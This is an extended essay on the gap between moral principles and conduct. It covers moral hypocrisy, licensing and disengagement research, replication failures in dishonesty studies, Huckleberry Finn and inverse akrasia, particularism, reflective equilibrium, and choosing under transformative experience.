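Loewenstein's account explains why people make resolutions that are too weak or walk into situations they should have avoided. It doesn't explain Austin's diner, who was calm throughout, or people who know exactly how tempted they will be and give in anyway.

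### Finding a way to look fair

So far Ruth has known what her principle requires, at least until she is tempted. People can also keep a principle but skew how they apply it in their own favour.

In a 1997 study, Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. Correct answers on one task earned raffle tickets, while the other task was dull and earned nothing. The students decided in private, and the other participant would believe the assignment was random. The researchers gave the students a coin and written instructions explaining that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance at the task with raffle tickets, for example by flipping a coin.

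Ten of the 20 students flipped the coin. Nine of them gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip it. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1% (11/1,024), so some must have ignored the result, flipped again or decided afterwards which side meant what. Yet the students who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than the others did.

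In later experiments, Batson's team labelled the sides of the coin to remove any doubt about the result, but most people who flipped it still got the better task. When participants faced a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, about half of those who flipped the coin got the better task.

Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. The students could instead have meant to be fair when they picked up the coin, then given in to self-interest when the toss went against them. That would be closer to weakness of will. The groups were very small, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

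The psychologist Albert Bandura described how people excuse themselves when more is at stake, a process he called moral disengagement. People can give a harmful act a milder name, compare it with something worse, say that someone else is responsible, play down the damage, or blame or dehumanise the victim. Without giving up her principle, Ruth might tell herself that other farms are much crueller, that the restaurant chose the supplier, and that the lamb is already dead.

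In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of 246 staff at three American prisons that carried out the death penalty. The staff who performed executions showed the most moral disengagement, and those who supported the families showed the least. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gianluca Gini and colleagues covered 27 samples of children and teenagers and found a correlation of .28 between moral disengagement and aggression. Neither result shows whether the disengagement came before the conduct. A boy may hit his classmates because he already has excuses for it, or he may find the excuses afterwards.

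### Good deeds as a licence

People also excuse a lapse by pointing to an earlier good deed. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone who has just behaved well feels free to behave worse. In a 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues found that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity.

This finding has not held up well. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) reports that the first two attempts to repeat the study did not confirm it. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect across the field at 0.31 standard deviations, but found larger effects in published than in unpublished studies. Kuper and Bott used two methods to correct a similar set of results for publication bias, which reduced the average effect to −0.05 and 0.18 respectively. They suspect the first figure may be too low and the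 second too high. A replication with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15.

Moral licensing may depend on having an audience. Across 115 experiments, the average effect was 0.65 when someone observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and about zero. If this is right, people behave worse after a good deed because they have already made a good impression and can risk damaging it a little, not because they privately feel they have earned it. However, most of this difference comes from comparing separate studies, not from randomly assigning participants to be observed, so the studies may differ in other ways.

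Good deeds can also make people behave better afterwards, because they want to be consistent. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists conditions that might determine whether people behave better or worse, such as whether the first deed required a sacrifice, but describes the question as "not well-understood".

### Reminders that did not work

If people cheat by bending their principles, reminding them of those principles at the right moment should make them more honest. Two well-known experiments seemed to confirm this.

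In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a test, while other students did. A 2018 replication in 25 laboratories found no such effect.

In 2012 Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported that people were more honest on tax and insurance forms when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct replication. All five original researchers took part in the later work.

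The following year Data Colada, a blog where behavioural scientists scrutinise published research, alleged that data in the 2012 paper were fraudulent, and the journal retracted it. A Harvard investigation later found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Psychological Science* retracted two of her other papers in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Harvard has since revoked her tenure. She maintains her innocence (Fox News, *Harvard revokes professor's tenure in rare move amid data manipulation allegations*).

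The problems in dishonesty research go beyond a few papers. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 results from 99 articles. Of these results, 69% were statistically significant, but Bartoš estimated that only about 8% would have been if researchers had reported every study they ran. He expected about 38% of the significant results to replicate. Of the 61 articles that reported more than one result, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. A single striking experiment on cheating therefore deserves little weight, although these findings don't discredit any particular study. All of the articles appeared before 2019, when many psychologists were still adopting stricter methods.

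### Principles as explanations found afterwards

In all of these accounts, Ruth's principle at least influences what she thinks is right. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2001 paper that moral principles usually have less influence than this. He proposed that people react emotionally to a case, quickly judge it on the basis of that reaction, and then look for reasons, mainly to persuade others. Ruth may have felt disgust at pictures of battery cages and later found a principle that fitted the feeling. If so, we should not expect the principle to govern what she does when the smell of lamb produces a different feeling.

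Haidt relied partly on interviews in which students heard about a brother and sister who decide to have sex once. The siblings use contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong. Many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a deformed child, and kept their view when the interviewer pointed this out. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. If those reasons had produced the judgement, learning that they didn't apply should have weakened it.

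Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. A student who thinks the experience would probably damage them has a good reason for her judgement. The volunteers in Sweden who defended answers they had never given are better evidence for Haidt, because the reasons they gave could not have led them to those answers.

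Other experiments show that arguments can change moral judgements. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people the same story about the siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that their behaviour was acceptable. The strong argument led to milder judgements, but only when people had to wait two minutes before answering.

Arguments can also change conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned students in four large philosophy classes to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

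Some students had also watched a video, so their feelings about it could have caused the change. In a follow-up, 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism, but only half of them watched footage of factory farms. Opinions shifted by about the same amount in both groups.

Haidt can accept much of this, because he always allowed that people change each other's minds, and these students discussed the arguments in groups. But the results count against any stronger claim that moral reasoning only defends judgements people have already made. They also suggest that the effect of moral reasoning is limited, since the students still bought meat in nearly half of their larger purchases after studying the arguments.

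### Plans and commitments

The best-tested way to act on an intention is to make an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Ruth would decide, "If the waiter asks for my order, I will ask for the risotto," instead of resolving to eat less meat. Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan strongly links a situation to a response, so the situation prompts the action. Ruth doesn't have to weigh up the menu when the lamb is most tempting.

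*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, an early meta-analysis of 94 tests, found that these plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Across a larger body of 642 tests, the average effects now range from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. At those averages, a typical person with a plan does better than 61% to 75% of people without one. The effects are larger when the plan has an if-then form, when people have rehearsed it, and when they strongly want to reach the goal.

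Simple prompts to plan have had smaller effects outside the laboratory. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 that 37% of employees got a flu vaccination when their reminder had a space to write down a date and time, compared with 33% of those who got an ordinary reminder. In a 2018 study by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, 877 gym members either wrote down when they would exercise over the next two weeks or recorded when they had exercised before. Planning did not increase how often they came. A plan may be more useful for a single appointment than for a habit like exercise, which people have to carry out again and again.

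A commitment device penalizes changing one's mind later or makes it impossible. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested one in the Philippines by offering bank customers a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. About 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group.

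Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account that would return their own money only if they passed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who didn't receive it. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 / 0.11). The difference persisted in a surprise test six months later.

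A commitment can also leave people worse off. Anett John (2020) studied a savings contract in which customers chose their own penalty for missing payments. Savings rose on average, but 55% of the customers who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many seem to have chosen a penalty too small to keep them to the plan. Choosing well required them to predict how strongly they would be tempted.

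## When conduct and principle conflict, which should give way?

If-then plans and commitment devices help people act on their principles, but this is an improvement only if the principles are good. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses how Huck does the right thing by violating his own principles.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. He grew up in Missouri among people who regard slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck resolves to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend.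 Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right.

Huck gives up a resolution without learning anything new, so he is weak-willed in Holton's sense. On Bennett's reading, he also acts against his own judgement. Yet few readers today would want him to have kept the resolution.

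Bennett points out that all of Huck's arguments favour turning Jim in. Huck has only sympathy on the other side, which Bennett treats as a feeling for someone in trouble, not a judgement about what one ought to do. Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone with such kind feelings, because principles protect people from behaving badly when they are angry, mean or depressed. Huck could instead have revised his principles, for example by concluding that nobody can own a person and that helping Jim was therefore not theft.

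Fighting in the First World War led the poet Wilfred Owen to revise his principles. He went from an enthusiastic soldier to a virtual pacifist and came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

But sympathy can also be a bad guide. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to hand the child over anyway. Bennett also thinks that people who fought for the Allies in the Second World War were right not to let its horrors turn them into pacifists. He offers no rule for deciding when sympathy should override principle.

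### Reasons Huck could not state

Huck may have been responding to good reasons, not just a feeling. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they recognise those reasons as moral. Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only to protect his reputation shows that doing the right thing is not enough to deserve praise.

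On Arpaly's reading, Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never put this into words. He has even apologised to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as less than human. If he cannot betray Jim because he sees him as a person, he acts for a good moral reason while believing he is doing wrong. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

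Acting on principle does not always deserve praise either. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes it is wrong to kill Jews but not other people. He would like to kill Tamara but holds back because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing because he wants to do what is right, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes killing her wrong.

Arpaly accepts that Huck would deserve no praise if he only had a soft spot for Jim, like the one people have for animals with big eyes. It is hard to tell from one act whether that was his only motive. Sliwa (2016) sets a stricter standard in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, where a person deserves moral credit only if she knows that her act is right.

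In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck was so unaware of his own reasons. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck cannot tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck was torn between two moral views and had no settled judgement to act against. He also thinks it would be baffling if Huck shared so much trust with Jim and never suspected that protecting him was in some way good. This account of Huck seems more believable, though it makes him a poorer example of inverse akrasia.

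On either account, reluctance to apply a principle can be a sign that something is wrong with it, even if the person cannot yet explain what, but a lack of reluctance does not show that the principle is sound. Bennett presents Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, as a man whose principles overrode his sympathies. Holton replies that Himmler had no sympathy for his victims in the first place. In the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler told his officers to be decent to "those of our own blood and to no one else".

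### Adding facts to a promise

Huck had terrible principles, but people with good principles also have trouble applying them, because a short principle leaves a lot out. Suppose Ruth believes that people should keep their promises, and she has promised to drive Daniel to the airport on Saturday morning. According to her principle, she should drive him.

Now suppose Ruth's neighbour collapses as she is leaving, and only she can get him to hospital in time. Nearly everyone would agree that she should break her promise. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross explained such cases with what he called prima facie duties. These duties, such as keeping promises, are always obligatory in a sense, but a more important duty can outweigh them. Ruth's promise still counts for something, so she should phone Daniel and perhaps pay for his taxi. Ross listed several such duties, but did not think it useful to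 look for principles without exceptions about what a person should do overall.

Suppose instead that the neighbour is well, but Daniel lied to get the promise. He told Ruth he was flying to his father's funeral, but he is going to the beach. Many people would say that she now owes him nothing, not even a phone call. If so, the lie has removed the promise's force rather than outweighed it.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that reasons often work this way. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on principles, and its opponents are called generalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his position with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and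 in some settings it may be a reason to keep quiet.

Dancy claims that a reason for doing something in one case can be a reason against it in another, but this is harder to illustrate with a promise. Suppose Daniel is a moneylender who extracts small promises from his debtors to get them used to obeying him, and Ruth has promised him a lift. Giving him the lift would be harmless if she had not promised it, but keeping her word will strengthen his hold over her. Her promise now seems to count against going. A generalist can answer that the real reason to stay at home is Daniel's hold over her, and that the promise itself does not count against going.

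Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defend generalism in a different way. They argue that even if the force of a reason depends on the circumstances, it may do so in a regular way that a longer principle could describe. Ruth's might become:

*If you freely promised to do something permissible, and the other person did not lie to get the promise, you have a reason to do it.*

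A particularist can add that Ruth knew Daniel was lying and promised anyway because she thought he needed a holiday. She can then hardly use the lie as an excuse. The generalist responds by changing the clause about lying to "and you did not promise because someone deceived you". The new clause deals with both cases and explains why the lie mattered in the first.

Particularists will expect a new fact to provide a counterexample to this version too. McKeever and Ridge reply that the revisions must eventually end. They argue that people with good judgement reliably get new cases right, and could not do so unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Critics answer that people learn many other things without relying on principles, and that even someone with excellent judgement might fail in a completely new situation.

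The promise example gives each side some support. As generalists would expect, every new fact so far has made a difference that someone could state and explain. But it was easy to see what Ruth should do before anyone had written the clause that covered her case, so the principle seems to follow the judgements instead of producing them.

Holton has proposed a compromise that keeps principles short. If Ruth made a promise, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one, she should keep her word. But she has to know that nothing else matters before she can apply the principle.

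A person who breaks a briefly stated principle may be acting on everything she believes, including exceptions she has never had to put into words. An observer who compares her conduct only with the stated principle will count this as a failure.

### Adjusting principles and judgements together

Most moral philosophers handle such conflicts by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The name also refers to the state the method aims at, in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

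1. Collect your judgements about cases, leaving out any you made when you were badly informed, upset or likely to gain from the answer.
2. Look for a principle that would explain them.
3. Test the principle on other cases, and consider the arguments for and against it.
4. Where the principle and a judgement conflict, revise one of them, then test again.

Suppose Carla sits on a hospital committee that decides who receives donated kidneys. She is confident that rich patients should not go ahead of poor ones, and that a doctor should not favour patients he likes. She also thinks that a man convicted of burglary should go behind everyone else. She settles on the principle of giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it.

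The principle fits Carla's first two judgements but conflicts with the one about the burglar. She asks whether an ambulance crew should leave an injured burglar until last, and is sure that it should not. She considers whether he deserves to wait, but a court has already decided his punishment, and losing his place in the queue was not part of it. She also remembers that someone burgled her house last year. She drops the judgement and keeps the principle.

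Next she considers two patients. One would gain 13 years from a transplant and joined the list last week. The other would gain 12 years and has already waited eight years. Under Carla's principle the newcomer should get the kidney, but she is confident that this would be unfair. She wonders whether she is just being sentimental about the patient who has waited, so she tries a case without illness, two families waiting for a council flat, and reaches the same judgment. She also notices that her principle would always put old people at the back of the queue, however long they had waited. This time she replaces the principle with one that gives weight to both benefit and waiting time, though she still has to decide how much weight to give each.

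Both times, Carla revised her principle or her conduct, whichever had less support from her other beliefs. She had no rule to follow, and someone with different beliefs could have made the opposite choice in each case.

### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that being confident of a moral belief is no reason to think it true. If Carla starts with prejudices, she may end with the same prejudices, only made more consistent. Miss Watson could have followed the same steps, since she was presumably sure that slaves were property and could easily have found a principle about theft that fit this belief.

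Rawls's restrictions on the starting judgements could even make this worse. He suggested leaving out judgements that people make when they are upset or have little confidence in. Huck was both upset and unsure when he protected Jim, so he would have had to discard his best moral judgement. Joseph Raz has argued against excluding doubtful judgements at the start, even though they may well be rejected during the process.

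Defenders of the method reply that Brandt's objection works only against a narrow version, in which people fit principles to their existing views with minor corrections. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from other subjects. Under the wide version, Miss Watson would have had to answer the case against slavery. Some philosophers also take other people's judgements into account. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response.

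Miss Watson might have followed the method and still kept her slaves. T. M. Scanlon accepts that a person can follow it conscientiously and reach unjustified principles. He suggests finding the point where her reasoning departed from ours and asking who made the better decision there. She could apply the same test to us, but any filter that excluded her beliefs from the start would rest on moral assumptions that also need a defence.

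Other critics think the wide version is too accommodating to be useful. Peter Singer calls it "close to vacuous", because its defenders can respond to any criticism by adding it to the list of things to consider. For example, they can tell people to correct for the effects of wording and order on their judgements, although philosophers who paused to reflect were no less affected by order. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, argues that the method cannot do what philosophers want a method to do. Scanlon concedes that the charge of emptiness is largely correct, but replies that the method still forbids treating any class of judgements as certain or worthless in advance.

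This defence is modest but probably adequate. Reflective equilibrium can expose a prejudice if the person seriously considers the objections to it, especially those of the people it harms, but it cannot make her consider them.

### Telling an exception from an excuse

Carla had time to think and nothing to gain from her revisions. Ruth can smell the lamb in front of her, and people in her position are good at persuading themselves that their principles allow what they want. Suppose she tells herself that it is acceptable to eat meat from a cruel farm when her grandmother has recommended the dish and would be hurt if she refused. She can test this exception in several ways.

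**Would she accept the exception when it is unpleasant for her?** If her grandmother had recommended the liver, which Ruth hates, she should be willing to eat it. If the exception covers only dishes she enjoys, it probably has little to do with her grandmother's feelings.

This test would wrongly count against some good exceptions. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, mentions that people may hurt an attacker in self-defense, and anyone who does so benefits from the exception. Bad exceptions can also pass the test, because fanatics make real sacrifices for terrible causes. Ruth also has to predict what she would do about the liver, and she may be wrong.

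**Would she have stated it beforehand?** On the bus, before she was hungry, Ruth could have resolved to avoid the lamb unless her grandmother recommended it. Generalists argue that people are less likely to bend a principle in their own favour if they adopted it before their interests were involved, and even less likely if they announced it publicly. Dancy thinks the only real remedy is to look at the case again as hard as one can and ask whether one is so different from other people. Generalists doubt this would help much, and research in other fields often finds that fixed rules outperform expert judgement.

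But nobody can list every exception in advance. Ruth's promise to Daniel did not mention collapsing neighbours, and Owen could not have known before the war what he would learn from a gas attack. People can also prepare their excuses early. If Ruth resolves on the bus to avoid lamb "except on special occasions", she has stated the exception beforehand and can still order whatever she likes.

**Would she grant it to others?** Ruth should be willing to let her neighbour eat the same meat whenever his relatives recommend it. If she would think less of him for it, she has no good reason to excuse herself.

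She can get around this test by describing the exception so narrowly that nobody else qualifies. A group can also pass the test together, as slave owners did when they respected one another's "property". The test works better if "others" includes whoever the exception harms. Miss Watson would have had to ask whether she could accept slavery if she were in Jim's place. Ruth would have to consider the lambs, although she can't ask them what they would accept.

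Huck does badly on these tests, although he passes the first, since he expected people to despise him for helping Jim. He could not have stated his exception beforehand, and he was horrified when Jim proposed to free his own children in the same way. But the tests are designed to identify people who make exceptions for their own benefit, and Huck was not one of them. Someone else who fails them may also have found a fault in her principle that she cannot yet explain.

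## How can someone choose when the choice will change what they value?

When Ruth tests an exception to her principle, she can rely on the values she has now. But some decisions change a person's values. Someone who has a child, emigrates or joins a religious order may come to care about different things, so when she makes the decision, she has to choose between using her current values and using the ones she may have later.

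### The standard rule

Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under uncertainty, works well for ordinary decisions. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, all things considered. To evaluate an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, and adds up the results:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is a way the world might turn out, P(s | a) is how likely she thinks s is if she chooses a, and U(a, s) is the utility of the result. She should choose the option with the highest V. If she is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, U depends on how much she minds getting wet, and she will mind about as much when it rains as she does when she leaves the house.

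Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a harder case. Aneri has two job offers, one from the police and one as a conservation officer. She currently prefers conservation because it would give her a little more freedom to direct her own work. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now. (The police recruits in the study Pettigrew cites already had fitting values early in their training, but suppose Aneri is right about herself.)

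The formula allows only one set of utilities, U. Aneri should choose conservation if she uses her present utilities, but she should join the police if she uses the ones she would have as a police officer.

Two of Pettigrew's other cases count against her simply going by the values she will have when she lives with the result. Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the book would no longer meet them. She will regret her choice whether or not she writes it. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to wish she had waited and had a different one, but that is hardly a reason to conceive now.

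### Paul's argument about parenthood

Aneri at least seems to know how much she would value each job. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience, meaning one that changes what a person values and whose nature she cannot know beforehand, don't know even this. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, applies the argument to having a first child:

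1. People usually decide by comparing what it would be like for them to have a child with what it would be like to remain childless.
2. To choose rationally on this basis, a person must be able to give each experience at least an approximate value.
3. She cannot know what it is like to have her own child until she has one.
4. So she cannot rationally give that experience even an approximate value.
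5. So if she chooses on this basis, neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice.

The third premise relies on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour, but learns something new when she first sees red. Beforehand, she cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position. Looking after a niece does not help enough, because holding someone else's baby differs too much from carrying, giving birth to and raising one's own.

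Having a child may also replace a person's core preferences with very different ones. The argument above does not depend on this claim, but such a change would make the problem more serious, because the person could not foresee the values she would use to judge the result.

Paul allows that someone could rationally have a child for other reasons, such as wanting to pass on her genes. But if she also cares what parenthood will be like, she has to weigh that too, and she faces the same problem unless those other reasons are strong enough to settle the matter alone.

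### Testimony, statistics and discovery

Every new experience is unknowable beforehand in a trivial sense. The blog Practical Ethics gives the example of spinning round to death metal, amid the smell of boiled cabbage, until too dizzy to stand. Paul's claim is meant to be deeper, because parenthood changes the person as well as being new. But she accepts that a first taste of Vegemite is also unknowable in the relevant sense. A tourist can rationally try it because, unlike having a baby, it risks little. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that Paul's original argument is fallacious, and that her later work challenges decision theory only by raising already familiar problems. On this view, the novelty of the experience adds no special problem.

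Other critics say that a prospective parent can learn what she needs to know from people who have children. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can choose rationally by relying on what others say about its value. Pettigrew shows how this might work. A person who does not know how much she would value being a parent can treat her own future utility as one more uncertain fact, like the weather. Suppose parents' reports suggest these chances:

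- 10% that being a parent would have a utility of 10 for her
- 60% that it would have a utility of 3
- 30% that it would have a utility of −12

The expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. She should therefore have a child if remaining childless has a utility of −2 for her, but not if it has a utility of 0.

Paul could object that these numbers are as unknowable as the experience. She argues that a person can't know what it is worth for Vegemite to taste delicious without knowing how intense the pleasure would be. But parents can compare having a child with things a childless person already knows, such as romantic love, close friendship or success at work. These comparisons give the childless person a rough idea of how much parents value having a child, without conveying what it is like.

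Paul also replies that someone who chooses this way has not really made the decision herself. In a passage Pettigrew quotes, she warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". The worry is reasonable when someone badly wants to remain childless and has a child only because most parents in a survey said they were happy. It is less convincing when someone uses other people's reports to predict her own reactions, as a patient might before an operation, because she still has to decide which parents resemble her and how much the result matters.

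Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. A traveller offered durian, a fruit many people love and many hate, can ask whether she wants to find out how it tastes, without guessing whether she will enjoy it. Likewise, a couple can ask whether they want to discover what being parents is like and who they would become.

Curiosity seems a good enough reason to try a fruit, but in *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen argues that finding out what an outcome is like cannot justify a major life choice, because much more important values are at stake. Pettigrew adds that a couple who consider only the value of discovery when deciding whether to have a child are ignoring everything else they care about, which is no better than considering only the beauty of the result. This seems right, because although the couple may want the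 discovery very much, they will also have a child to look after.

Testimony is therefore the better answer to Paul's problem, but it doesn't help with Deborah's. Parents judge parenthood by values they may have gained from being parents. A childless person can learn from their reports how she would feel about being a parent, but not whether she should choose by her present values or theirs.

### The Russian nobleman

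Some people try to settle such a conflict in advance. The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young nineteenth-century Russian count who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals as they grew older. So he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks Anna to cancel the document.

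Parfit thinks that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because a person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. But Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man Anna made the promise to. Two selves are connected to the extent that they share memories, beliefs and values, and Pyotr has lost the ideals that mattered most to him.

A simpler explanation is that Pyotr foresaw the request and asked Anna to refuse it, so making the request can hardly cancel the promise. A smoker who tells a friend to keep his cigarettes hidden however much he begs has made a similar arrangement, and nobody thinks he becomes someone else when he begs. But the smoker will probably be grateful in the morning, whereas Pyotr may regret losing his land until he dies.

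Parfit's explanation also raises a difficulty, because if the older Pyotr is a different man, the younger one gave away somebody else's inheritance.

Readers' sympathy for the peasants may influence their verdict more than either explanation does. Suppose the young Pyotr had believed in serfdom and made Anna promise never to let him give the land away if he became a socialist. Few people today would want her to keep that promise. If so, the original case shows that most readers prefer the young man's values to the old man's, not that earlier values have authority over later ones.

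Often neither set of values is clearly better. In Pettigrew's example, a pension scheme offers to give 10% of Fernando's payments to effective charities after he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision. He now wants to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Both wishes are decent, so he can't decide by asking which self has the better values.

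### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew, who wrote the book after spending years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, proposes a compromise. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. Each self's utilities count, but some may count more than others:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

U₁ to Uₙ are the person's utilities at different times in state s, and α₁ to αₙ are the weights she gives them. The weights add up to 1 and may differ from one state to another. P still represents only her present beliefs, because her selves at different times all want their beliefs to be true, and if she is rational she has already taken account of any evidence about what they will think. But they have no such shared aim when they value different things.

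In one version of Aneri's case, police work has a utility of 3 for her now and would have a utility of 10 once she was a police officer. Conservation has a utility of 5 for her now and would still have a utility of 5 if she chose it. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w, leaving 1 − w for her future self:

- **Police:** 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w
- **Conservation:** 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

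The two are equal when w is 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 5 | Police |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

These numbers can be compared only if both selves use the same scale. The size of a unit of utility is arbitrary, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If Aneri's future self used units twice as large, her 10 would become a 5, and conservation would score higher whenever the present self had any weight.

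One proposal for comparing the utilities of different selves is to set each self's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then a man could raise the utility of his lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture, because this would lower the bottom of his scale. Another proposal is for Aneri to imagine being each self and compare their utilities directly, but Paul would say she cannot do this when the change is great enough. Pettigrew rejects both proposals, though he thinks a related method can work.

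The verdict can also depend on how detailed the descriptions of outcomes are. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. When he distinguishes between Sophie being an introvert and an extrovert, adopting her scores 0. This is because his future selves mostly value whichever kind of daughter they believe they have, while the formula combines their values with his present beliefs. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which is hard for someone who cannot foresee what those things will be.

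### What could justify the weights?

Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can reward lowering one's standards, even though it might seem the fairest choice. Suppose a woman's society has a utility of 2 for her past and present selves because it oppresses her. If she campaigns for change, society will improve and have a utility of 4 for all three selves. If she instead teaches herself to accept the oppression, the unchanged society will have a utility of 9 for her future self. With equal weights, campaigning scores 4 and acceptance scores (2 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4.33, so the formula favors acceptance. By choosing it, she would deliberately give herself an adaptive preference, which is formed by adjusting one's wants to a restricted set of options.

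Pettigrew therefore suggests that people may give more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to their present ones. This reduces the incentive to adapt, but it protects bad values. Miss Watson, who owned Jim in *Huckleberry Finn*, would have given little weight to a future self who rejected slavery. Pettigrew allows that a self with impermissible values might get no weight, but Miss Watson would have to decide which values were impermissible.

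A person's past values may also matter to the choice. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because a person may be benefiting from sacrifices that a past self made. A woman who once spent every evening studying to become a doctor might have reason to give that ambition some weight, even if she would now prefer to sell boats.

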